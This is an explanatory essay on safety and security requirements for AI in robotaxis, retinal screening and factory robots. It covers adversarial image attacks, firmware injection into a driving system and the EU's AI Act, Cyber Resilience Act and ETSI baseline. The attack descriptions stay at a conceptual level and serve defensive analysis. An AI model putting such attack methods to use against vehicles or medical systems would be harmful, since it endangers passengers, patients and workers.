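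Authorized participants can cause harm without breaking any access rule. In *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design*, Hamad and Steinhorst (2023) describe factory machines from different suppliers that compete for the same job, and self-driving cars that get through a traffic jam faster by driving close enough to other cars to trigger those cars' safety routines. Whether this counts as an attack depends on what the participants owe each other, which differs between a factory and a road.

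The second premise concerns risk. A relay wears out at a certain rate whatever it protects, but an attacker chooses targets. Roughly, an attack is worthwhile if

p · G > c

where p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the attacker's cost, including the risk of being caught. Suppose breaking into a delivery robot costs a thief the equivalent of €30 and works half the time. A €15 pizza offers an expected gain of €7.50, so few thieves will bother, but a €600 phone offers €300. The robot, its lock and its software are the same in both cases. Its developer therefore cannot estimate the frequency of attacks without knowing what it carries.

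Attackers also undermine arguments that assume components fail independently. Two sensors may rarely miss the same pedestrian by chance, but an attacker who has found a way to blind both can do so at will.

Cryptographers often assume the strongest possible attacker, which lets them set aside the question of motive. This works well for a digital signature, which should resist anyone who lacks the key, but not for a car's camera in a public street. A prankster can put up a genuine stop sign where none belongs, and the car's classifier will read it correctly. No improvement to the classifier prevents this, so the car's developer has to decide which deceptions are likely enough to guard against.

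### Controls that every sector can share

There is good reason to doubt the group's "likely". *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes separate Chinese terms for safety and security, takes up Bloomfield and Rushby's contrast between safety, which is about harm that a system does to its environment, and security, which is about harm that the environment does to the system. Describing the first kind of harm takes knowledge of streets, patients or workshops, but the second kind affects files, keys, programs and networks, which are much alike in every industry.

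Consider these four rules:

- The system installs an update only after verifying its digital signature.
- Each user and program has only the permissions it needs.
- Developers record where their training data came from and protect the data against alteration.
- The manufacturer provides a way to report vulnerabilities and acts on the reports.

An inspector could find most violations of these rules without knowing whether the product reads road signs or retinal scans. The rules are close to being filled-in requirements that every application can share. In Jackson's terms, they can be shared because the relevant part of the environment E is the same in every application. For example, nobody can forge a signature without the key, whether the system is in a clinic or a car.

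A requirement that doesn't name the application can still contain words whose meaning depends on it. The UK Government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* allows an AI system permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality". A retinal program might need patients' addresses if it sends appointment letters, but not if it only grades pictures. Once developers have decided what the system should do, they can automate much of the work of checking its permissions. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for self-driving software that finds modules with more permissions than they need and restricts them.

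Common controls may also be insufficient for a particular application. Hamad and Steinhorst describe an attack that delays the messages used to synchronize clocks on different machines, without changing their content, so that authentic messages produce a wrong time. A clock error of 0.1 seconds would not matter in a retinal test, but if two cars travelling at 30 metres per second exchange their positions, it makes each position wrong by 3 metres.

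For machines that act in the physical world, the failure of a common security control can invalidate the whole safety case. In Zhao's example, the developers of a self-driving car claim to have mitigated every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check and installs an update that changes a threshold in the perception software. Even if the hazard analysis was thorough, its conclusion no longer applies to the software in the car.

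### One weakness in three settings

Whatever an image classifier's task, an attacker can alter its input so that it gives a wrong answer. Security engineers call this an adversarial or evasion attack. The following comparison considers a car that adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, a retinal test that runs on a server, and a camera that rejects cracked metal parts on a production line.

| | Road signs | Retinal images | Parts on a line |
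|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Anyone in the street can alter what the camera sees | Staff, suppliers or intruders who reach the picture between camera and server | Staff, suppliers of parts, or intruders on the plant's network |
| Likely motive | Mischief, sabotage, protest | Billing fraud, extortion | Selling defective parts, sabotage, extortion |
| Harm | A collision within seconds | Missed disease or needless referrals, perhaps for many patients | Defective parts that fail later in somebody else's product |
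| Time to respond | Seconds | Usually days or weeks | Until the parts leave the plant |
| Safe reaction | Compare the sign with the map and slow down gently | Withhold the result, take new pictures or refer the patient | Hold the batch and inspect it by other means |

The time available to respond varies widely. A car at 50 kilometres per hour reaches a sign 50 metres away in 3.6 seconds. At one part per second, the production line may check 28,800 parts in an eight-hour shift, but the plant can still find and recheck them all if it keeps them in a warehouse for a day. Retinal pictures stay on the server, so a corrected program can grade them again.

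These differences determine who can respond. Companies often send security reports to a central team of experts, but Hamad and Steinhorst note that handling an incident sometimes takes days or weeks, and that the attack may cut the connection. The clinic could often wait for such a team, but the car has to react by itself, so its developers must decide in advance how it should behave under attack.

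Attackers' motives also vary more than the word "attacker" implies. Curran and colleagues warn that if self-driving cars collect too much data about passers-by, people may start wearing clothing that confuses object detectors, which would put the wearers in more danger. These people would not want to cause a crash, so a threat analysis that considered only criminals would miss them. The best remedy might be to collect less data.

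The same machine can face different risks at different times. An attack on a car's satellite positioning matters much less in a car park than on a motorway. Hamad and Steinhorst find that risk assessments in many fields neglect such differences, and they recommend that systems reassess the risk while in use.

### What robustness to small pixel changes leaves out

One way to measure resistance to altered images makes no reference to the application. Let x be an image, xᵢ the brightness of pixel i, and f(x) the classifier's answer. The classifier is robust at x if

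f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

In other words, the answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each pixel may change by up to about 3 per cent of the range. Researchers can apply this test, with the same wording, to images of road signs, retinas or metal parts.

However, the test fits few real attackers. Someone in the street cannot adjust every pixel by 3 per cent, but can put a sticker on the sign. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 640 by 480 image affects only 0.13 per cent of the pixels, but it may change them by far more than ε, which the test does not cover. An intruder who can edit the picture file could make the tiny changes, but could also replace the whole picture with another patient's. Even a perfectly robust classifier would then diagnose the other patient's eye.

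A tolerance ε that is useful in one application can be dangerous in another. A classifier that reads road signs should not mistake a 30 for an 80 because of a 3 per cent change in the image. But a classifier that inspects metal parts must detect hairline cracks, which may differ from their surroundings by only a few levels of brightness. If ε is too large, the robustness requirement forces it to give cracked and sound parts the same answer. The definition of robustness is domain-neutral, but ε is another value that must be set for each application.

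Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in the British–Japanese project *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, rejected this kind of evidence for a related reason. Robustness at individual images ("pointwise robustness") does not show that the whole system is robust. They suspected that some vision algorithms might be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though engineers might be able to state checkable properties for other learned parts, such as planning.

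Developers can improve resistance to known attacks by including altered images in the training data. According to Curran and colleagues, this may slightly reduce performance under normal conditions. In the first of the two screening districts, where 2,000 of 10,000 people had diabetic eye disease, losing one percentage point of sensitivity would mean 20 more missed cases. That loss is not worth accepting if the clinic's images never leave a well-protected network, though a similar loss may be worth accepting for a camera that anyone can approach.

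### From a misread image to a dangerous movement

Fooling a classifier does not necessarily endanger anyone. Curran and colleagues found that studies of attacks on vehicle perception measure success very differently. Some count a single wrong classification as success, while others count evading a popular defence. Few establish whether the car then does anything dangerous, and those that do cover a narrow range of situations.

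An attack's success rate against the classifier can differ greatly from its success rate against the car. Suppose the software sees a sign in 30 successive pictures and accepts a reading only if at least 20 of them agree. If an attack produces the same wrong reading in half the pictures, independently each time, the car accepts that reading in only 5 per cent of attempts. If the attack works in 80 per cent of pictures, the car accepts it in 97 per cent. A sticker stays in place from one picture to the next, so the results are unlikely to be independent, and the 5 per cent figure could be far too low. Even after accepting a wrong reading, the car may not act on it if its map shows a different limit. The same error does less harm if the system only displays the sign to a human driver.

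One of the studies that Curran and colleagues review did trace an attack to its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. The attackers injected code into the vehicle's firmware, the basic software of its devices, and altered sensor data while Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo 7.0, was running. They caused emergency braking or collisions both when the system relied on lidar and when it combined lidar with a camera. Merely replaying stored sensor data also led to serious accidents.

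These results show the limits of two common defences. A second sensor gives little protection if the attacker can alter the data from both, and robustness to pixel changes gives none against a replayed recording, because every image in it is genuine. Protecting the firmware, for instance by verifying signatures, addresses the cause more directly and is one of the controls all sectors can share. An attack on a vehicle need not involve a learned component. Ranjbar and colleagues cite a remote attack on an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee that gave the attackers control of critical functions.

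Ranjbar and colleagues also review systems that learn a vehicle's normal network traffic and report deviations. One of them, INDRA, detected over 80 per cent of intrusions for many types of attack, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If a car checked ten message sequences per second, even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 36 false alarms an hour. A car that pulled over at each one would be unusable and would often block the road, whereas a factory could send the same alarms to a technician.

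### A baseline for AI and the methods of the sectors

The European standards body ETSI has written a security baseline for AI in all industries, EN 304 223. The final text, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), was adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on the British code and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

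The baseline has 13 principles in five phases, from design to the end of a system's life. Their subjects include threats, human responsibility, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation, testing, updates, monitoring and the disposal of data and models. ETSI (2025) divided the 13 principles of an earlier version, published in April 2025, into 72 trackable items, so the text is more specific than the number of principles suggests. ETSI has also prepared separate documents with examples and a method for assessing conformity.

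Some of the principles are nearly complete instructions, such as the one to document data, models and prompts. Others leave the main decision to the developer. Principle 9 is to conduct "appropriate" testing, and the same word made the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives hard to check. Principle 3, to evaluate the threats and manage the risks, requires every developer to have a threat model, but the threat model for a road sign reader is useless for a retinal test. The baseline is thus partly a set of shared requirements and partly a template that developers fill in for each application.

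Sector-specific methods supply more of the missing content. For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from the first concept to decommissioning. Hamad and Steinhorst report that engineers judge the damage from an attack mainly by its effects on safety, finances, operation and privacy. Unlocking the doors of parked cars would therefore score low on safety and higher on finances, while disabling the brakes would score high on safety.

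For industrial control systems, IEC 62443 divides security work among the plant's owner, the integrator and the supplier of each product. It also uses security levels, and railways have adopted a similar approach. The *Security Guideline* (2023), from the European railway initiatives EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA, includes a catalogue of threats, links each threat to basic security requirements and sets target security levels. Engineers using it also define a target risk and assess the actual risk. Railway projects can share a catalogue instead of each starting from scratch because they use similar equipment and face similar attackers.

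American rules for medical devices start from the individual product. The FDA considers a retinal test's cybersecurity together with its intended use, so it can account for details such as the test running on a server.

Requirements still need tailoring within a sector. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) notes that the existing vehicle standards had no specific guidelines for AI. For the paper, a car parts supplier, a testing company and Germany's federal cybersecurity office wrote 50 generic requirements for auditing AI in vehicles and estimated the effort of transferring them from one use to another. They published ratings for three of the requirements.

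| Requirement | Applying it | Work to make it specific | How testable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Complex | Major | High |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent of each other | Simple | Minor | High |
| Developers explain the model's decisions | Complex | Minor | Medium |

The worst-case requirement covers deliberate attacks as well as bad weather and poor light. Of the three requirements, it deals most directly with attacks and needs the most tailoring, even though all the uses are in vehicles. For a sign reader, someone has to decide which alterations to a sign the requirement covers and which confusions between signs are tolerable. The rule about independent data changes little from one use to another because it concerns how developers organize their work.

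### Which property comes first

Confidentiality, integrity and availability have the same definitions everywhere, but their order of importance depends on the harm an attack could cause. For an archive of retinal pictures, confidentiality matters a great deal, because stolen medical data can't be made secret again. The test can often be unavailable for a day without much harm. For a robot arm, the integrity of the speed limit comes first. The arm's joint positions are hardly worth stealing, though a competitor might want the production program. An insulin pump needs both correct commands and uninterrupted operation, and most patients would accept some loss of privacy to keep it working.

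Priorities can also differ among the people affected by the same machine. A robotaxi company may be most concerned about keeping its models secret, its passengers about the brakes, and pedestrians about the pictures the car takes of them. Curran and colleagues criticize research on vehicle privacy for focusing on companies' models rather than intrusive data collection. A requirement to "protect confidentiality" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose information it covers.

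Protecting one property can weaken another. Ranjbar and colleagues explain that encrypting and authenticating messages inside a vehicle takes computing time and can make urgent messages late. Suppose a control unit must process 20 messages every 10 milliseconds. At 0.4 milliseconds per message, it finishes in 8 milliseconds. If authentication adds 0.15 milliseconds to each message, it needs 11 and misses the deadline. If it authenticates only the ten most critical messages, it finishes in 9.5. A framework called SEDAN refines this choice by adjusting the protection of each message to its criticality under ISO 26262. In experiments with data from a Chevrolet Camaro, it met all safety-critical deadlines. But SEDAN depends on information about what each message does in the car, so a generic instruction to encrypt everything could not replace it.

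### Locking out the people who come to help

Access control assumes that authorized people can identify themselves, which may be impossible in an emergency. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, a police officer drove it out of the way. If only the owner's staff could have moved the car, it would have stayed in the street until one of them responded. But letting any stranger drive it would make it easy to steal.

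Zhao lists emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections among the safety features that give attackers new ways in. A password shared by every fire crew in a country will not stay secret for long, but if each car has its own, a crew may not find it in time.

One compromise is to let unidentified people do only what makes the machine safer. For example, anyone may press the emergency stop on a robot arm, but only authorized staff may restart it. That rule fails in applications where stopping is unsafe, such as an insulin pump or a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Moving the robotaxi is safer, so its developers might let anyone present move it up to 50 metres at walking pace and have it report each use. A thief would gain little from that, although a prankster could still leave the robotaxi across a junction.

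Requiring physical presence also reduces the number of possible attackers. Only someone at the scene can misuse a button inside the car, and only on one car at a time. A remote command with the same effect could reach the entire fleet. That difference holds in every industry, but whether help can arrive in person depends on the application. A nurse can reach a hospital pump within minutes, while a patient using a pump at home may have nobody nearby.

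### When several industries share one flaw

Separate threat analyses can all be correct and still underestimate an attack on a component that their industries have in common. Suppose an attacker would have to spend €300,000 to find and exploit a flaw in an image-processing library, after which each target brings in an average of €20. The library is in 5,000 robotaxis, 8,000 retinal cameras and 4,000 inspection stations. The expected income is €100,000 from the cars, €160,000 from the clinics and €80,000 from the factories. An analyst in any one sector would conclude that the attack does not pay. Together, the three sectors offer €340,000, so it does. (All the figures are invented.)

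Finding such common components is hard. According to Hamad and Steinhorst, an autonomous vehicle contains 70 to 100 electronic control units and more than 100 million lines of code, usually from many companies, and one outdated library can give an attacker a way into the whole system. Bloomfield and colleagues add that ML development relies on long chains of libraries and tools, and that faults in them can affect the accuracy of the learned component. An error in a third-party image-resizing program could therefore affect systems in a car, a clinic and a factory.

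If each sector keeps its own vulnerability reports, a discovery in one may not reach the others. A maker of retinal cameras might find a flaw in software that robotaxis also use, correct its own product and inform the medical regulator, while the robotaxis continue to use the old version. The correction can even put the robotaxis at greater risk, since attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. The WannaCry ransomware succeeded because many users had not installed an existing patch for the vulnerability it exploited.

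Separate regimes also duplicate work. Bloomfield and colleagues found that standards for autonomous vehicles and robots often overlapped but did not necessarily agree, for example on risk management. A library's supplier may have to answer the same questions about updates and access control in three different formats. Cross-references between standards reduce this work. *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024), a security standard for internet-connected radio equipment, maps its requirements to the part of IEC 62443 on industrial components and to ETSI's baseline for consumer devices, so a supplier may be able to reuse some of its evidence.

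ETSI's principles on tracking assets, securing the supply chain and documenting models would at least help each company find out whether it uses the faulty component. But ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to systems with open-source models, which companies in different industries can easily adopt.

A flaw in a shared model is also harder to correct than one in a software library. Programmers can often repair a library by changing a few lines, but correcting a model may require retraining, which can change its answers to ordinary pictures. The robotaxi company then has to repeat its driving tests, the maker of the retinal test has to show that sensitivity has not fallen, and the factory has to check that the camera still finds cracks. The three may need very different lengths of time to remove the flaw, even if they learn of it on the same day.

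## Two EU laws written for every sector: the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

One flaw in a software library can affect cars, clinics and factories, which is a good reason to cover all three with a single law. The European Union has two such laws. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Legislators wrote both without knowing which products would have to comply, and both leave some industries to their own rules.

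### High-risk systems and the word "appropriate"

Apart from its outright bans, the AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does recruitment, exam marking and border control. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and product law requires an independent body to assess that product before sale. This second condition covers the retinal test, the robotaxi and some robot arms.

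Providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market, have to meet the same list of requirements whatever the system does. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires the systems to comply "taking into account their intended purpose" and the state of the art. Four of the requirements correspond closely to dependability and security.

| Duty | Fixed for every sector | Left open |
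|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse; test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | The thresholds, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Keep it consistent over the system's life; state it in the instructions for use | The measure and the value |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Withstand errors and faults as far as possible; limit harmful feedback in systems that keep learning after sale | Whether to use redundancy, a backup or another method |
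| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resist outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | The measures, which must suit the circumstances and the risks |

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and gives no value for any of them. It also leaves the methods of measurement open, though the European Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks. For cybersecurity, the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, lists attacks that providers should counter "where appropriate", such as tampering with training data.

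Nobody could tell from these articles whether a retinal test that finds 87 per cent of cases is accurate enough. An inspector could tell, however, that a company had chosen its pass mark only after seeing the results, and this would break Article 9 for a retinal test and a recruitment program alike. The Act therefore turns the requirement template into law. A developer who ignores the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives pays no penalty, whereas a provider who ignores these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (Smaller companies face lower limits.)

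### Standards that are to supply the detail

The legislators expected engineers to define "appropriate" more precisely through harmonised standards. These carry the same presumption of compliance as the robot standard ISO 10218, but companies may comply in other ways. The European Commission applied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 in its request to the standards bodies. The work went to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before the presumption takes effect, according to its *General FAQ*.

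The first standard for the Act appeared only in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, covering how a provider organizes its work, that is "not specific to any sector". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it starts to apply as a harmonised standard. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because the Commission's AI Office had indicated in May 2024 that that standard was not fully aligned with the Act (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*).

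Most of the technical standards are unfinished. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the committee has published 18 standards and is developing 35 more. Drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, went out for comment in May 2026. Publication of the logging standard is planned for 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

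To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish a standard without the usual final vote if the consultation on the draft goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version. Companies may therefore have to follow a first edition with faults already pointed out in the consultation.

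People outside the committee have also questioned who writes these texts. The European Ombudsman received a complaint from an organisation that had asked the Commission about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the committee. This matters because whoever writes a standard that defines "acceptable risk" decides something the legislators left open. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and helped to write the quality management standard, takes a more favourable view of the result so far. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports ANEC's view that consumers will get stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

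A standard written for every sector, even when finished, cannot set the pass mark for a retinal test, and legislators have since accepted that further standards are necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the Commission to request standards that combine the Act's requirements with those of individual product laws.

### The delay of 2026

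The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council justified this by saying that standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were late, and that these delays threatened to raise costs significantly.

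This is the best evidence so far of what happens when a legislator sets general requirements before anyone has specified the details. It does not prove that the missing details caused all of the delay. The late standards are also mostly written for all sectors, so some of the delay must come from the difficulty of getting so many countries and companies to agree.

The Commission had proposed to start the duties only once the supporting standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Companies can plan for fixed dates, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. If the logging standard appears on schedule and then takes three months to gain legal effect, as the quality management standard did, providers of Annex III systems will have about three months left to apply it.

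### Two lists of product law

*Annex I* of the AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) divides EU product law into two lists, Section A and Section B. Section A includes medical devices, and the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under it, alongside the product law. Section B includes civil aviation and motor vehicles. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, and the Commission has to work the requirements into each sector's own legislation.

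A robotaxi is therefore nominally high-risk, but its maker follows vehicle law. When the Commission writes new rules under that law, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. There is no deadline, and "take into account" allows the Commission to conclude that an existing rule is sufficient. One such rule could be the requirement in Regulation 2022/1426 that automated driving systems have a safety concept.

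The maker of a retinal test has to comply with both medical law and the AI Act, but one independent body checks the device against both in a single procedure. Such bodies need a designation for this work, and a new annex classifies them using codes for product laws and technologies. To assess the retinal test, a body would need the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images. The legislators thus recognized that assessors need to know medicine as well as neural networks.

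The Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A but gave their manufacturers some regulatory relief. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical law, or another law in Section A, already gives equal or better protection than the AI Act, so that it can limit the corresponding duty in the Act. Until then, manufacturers cannot be sure which duties will remain, and they will have one year to prepare for them.

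A transitional rule may also discourage improvement. If a company sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. A manufacturer that knows its retinal test performs poorly on patients with cataracts might put off retraining it, because the better version would have to meet those duties.

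The European Union moved machinery, including the robot arm, from the list in Section A to the list in Section B. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The instruction for machinery law is therefore more exact than the one for vehicle law, and it also sets a deadline.

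| | Robotaxi | Retinal test | Robot arm with a learned safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product law | Vehicle approval | Medical Devices Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
| List in the AI Act | Section B | Section A | Section B since July 2026 |
| How the requirements reach it | The Commission takes them into account in new vehicle rules | Directly | The Commission adds equivalents to machinery law |
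| Deadline | None | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

### When a robot's network counts as a safety component

Whether a robot arm is high-risk depends on its design. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count. If a neural network determines when the arm must stop for a person, it is clearly a safety component. If the network only steers the arm, and a separate laser scanner stops it in time whatever the network commands, the integrator can argue that a failure of the network endangers nobody. This argument fails if the network can cause harm that the scanner does not prevent, such as by making the gripper throw a part over the fence. If the argument holds, the scanner would save legal work as well as engineering work.

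The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its rules on learned behaviour predate the AI Act. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as the corresponding systems built into machines. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times.

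A whole sector can share the limit on task and movement space, since every machine has some space in which it may move. "Self-evolving" is less clear. It covers a robot that goes on learning in the factory, but most networks in safety functions would learn only before sale and then stay fixed. The term hardly seems to describe these networks, although the reference to machine learning suggests that the legislators had them in mind. A manufacturer who reads the term narrowly could avoid the independent assessment, and with it the high-risk class, for a network whose errors are just as dangerous.

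### The Cyber Resilience Act

The second law has a similar structure. EUR-Lex's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives its subject as "horizontal cybersecurity requirements", which means requirements across sectors. A manufacturer must ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and uses a risk assessment to decide how the more detailed requirements apply. Several of these leave little to interpret:

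- The product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.
- Its default settings are secure.
- The manufacturer can correct vulnerabilities through updates, and does so throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.
- The manufacturer keeps a list of the product's software components.

The duty to report started first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

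The Cyber Resilience Act excludes sectors that have their own security rules, even though shared requirements are easier to write for security than for accuracy. It does not cover medical devices, motor vehicles under EU approval rules, certified aviation products or marine equipment. Of the three machines in the table, it covers only the robot arm.

The exclusions weaken one of the main arguments for a cross-sector law. Suppose again that robotaxis, retinal cameras and factory inspection stations all use the same faulty image library. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, only the maker of the inspection stations has to report an attack on the library. The makers of the other two products follow their own sectors' reporting rules, which don't guarantee that a warning reaches the factory. The gap is smaller if the library is itself a commercial product, because its supplier then has duties under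 the Act.

The Omnibus also repeats a rule linking the two laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. This spares some providers a second assessment. It does not directly help the providers of the three machines, because the robotaxi and the retinal test are outside the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's cybersecurity article no longer applies directly to the robot arm.

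### A delivery robot in a hospital

These classifications matter a great deal for a product that crosses sector boundaries, such as a robot that carries meals, linen and medicines along hospital corridors at walking pace. The robot uses a camera and a neural network to detect people and stop in front of them. Carrying things is not a medical purpose, so the robot is a machine, and its network is a safety component.

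The manufacturer then offers a second version for the emergency department. It has the same wheels, brakes and person detector, but it also takes patients' temperature and pulse and suggests which patients the nurses should see first. These added functions have a medical purpose, and if the manufacturer sells the robot as one product, the whole robot becomes a medical device.

| | Delivery only | Delivery and triage |
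|---|---|---|
| Product law | Machinery Regulation | Medical Devices Regulation, plus machinery safety requirements where these are more specific |
| AI requirements | Those the Commission adds to machinery law | The AI Act, directly |
| The hospital's duties under the AI Act's high-risk rules | None | Assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| Security | Cyber Resilience Act | Medical device law and the AI Act |

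Both versions could run over a patient because of the same gap in the training data. Yet the hospital has legal duties to oversee the AI only in the triage version, because the list of rules that the Commission must carry over into machinery law leaves out the duties of users. Workplace safety law may still require something similar for the other version. Once the Commission has added AI requirements to machinery law, some of them could also apply to the triage version, on top of the AI Act.

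It is also uncertain when the duties start for an emergency triage system that is a medical device. They start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, and in August 2028 for medical devices. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure applies to a system in both groups, but does not expressly specify which start date applies.

The manufacturer can simplify matters by selling the triage program as a separate medical device carried on a robot. It then has to keep a file for each product, and somebody still has to examine how the two interact. For example, neither assessment would necessarily cover the triage program sending the robot hurrying to a patient through a crowded waiting room.

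If the hospital wants the robot to cross a road to another building, EU law still does not treat the robot as a car, because vehicle approval covers vehicles designed to go faster than 25 kilometres per hour. Whether the robot may cross depends on national traffic law. But its person detector has to deal with headlights, rain and cyclists, which are not found in corridors.

### Duplicate work against missing protection

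Supporters of sector-specific rules mainly object to doing the same work twice. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a machine builder will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, welcomes the amended rules as more proportionate and friendlier to innovation.

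The opposing argument is that AI brings its own risks to every product, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak resistance to attack. The European Parliament and Council used this argument in the Omnibus, where they wrote that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. A few paragraphs later, they justified their decision to move machinery by saying that the two laws "might lead to overlaps" and by citing the "specific nature" of the sector. They did not explain what is specific about machinery, and makers of medical devices, who also manage risks under their own law, could make the same case. The different treatment looks more like a political compromise than a finding about the technology.

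Which arrangement costs a company less depends on how many sectors it sells to. Let a be the working days needed to meet the AI requirements once, in a form that several products can share, and let d be the extra days per product that a cross-sector law adds by repeating what sector law already demands. For k sectors, the cross-sector law costs a + kd days. If every sector has its own version of the AI requirements and the company can reuse nothing, it pays ka. The cross-sector law is cheaper when

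(k − 1) · a > k · d

If a is 40 days and d is 15 (invented values), a company in one sector spends 55 days under the cross-sector law and 40 under its own sector's law. A supplier of person detectors for cars, hospitals and factories spends 85 days under the cross-sector law and 120 under three separate sector laws. A machine builder can therefore prefer a sector law while a component supplier prefers the cross-sector one, and both can be right about which law means less work for them.

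The calculation leaves out the people whom the machines might injure. Machinery is already out of Section A, so if the Commission misses its deadline for machinery, the AI Act's requirements will not apply in the meantime. Builders would then have only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules to follow, and workers might have less protection. If the Commission is late with its guidance on medical devices, the duties still start in August 2028, but manufacturers will be less certain how to meet them.

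Gaps can also go unnoticed. In 2024 the legislators changed aviation law so that future rules would take the AI Act into account, but they did not amend all the relevant articles, and the Omnibus had to add the same sentence to seven more. This seems to have harmed nobody, since the duties were not yet in force. Gaps are harder to discover than duplicate work, because companies complain about duplicate work, while a patient in a corridor has no reason to know which list the robot is on.

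## General-purpose models and robots: requirements when the application is unknown

General-purpose AI models are sold without a specified job, unlike the hospital's delivery robot, whose job was known before anyone had to decide which law applied to it. They are trained on a very wide range of text, images and computer code, so the same copy can draft a contract, summarise a patient's notes or operate a web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers the company's new top model for "your hardest projects", leaving the buyer to decide what those are.

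Developers test general-purpose models extensively before they have customers. IFIP Working Group 10.4's conclusion that requirements depend on the application would imply that there is nothing to test at that stage. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on an earlier model, covers resistance to manipulation, obedience to restrictions, deception of users and answers to health questions, among other subjects. The health tests assume a field of use, but the others do not seem to.

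### Safety work before and after somebody chooses a use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" work on a general model from "downstream" work on a system for a particular use. Upstream, developers measure what the model can do, ask experts to make it misbehave ("red teaming"), retrain it and add filters. Downstream, engineers start from a hazard in one setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, then trace its possible causes and add controls until the risk is acceptable.

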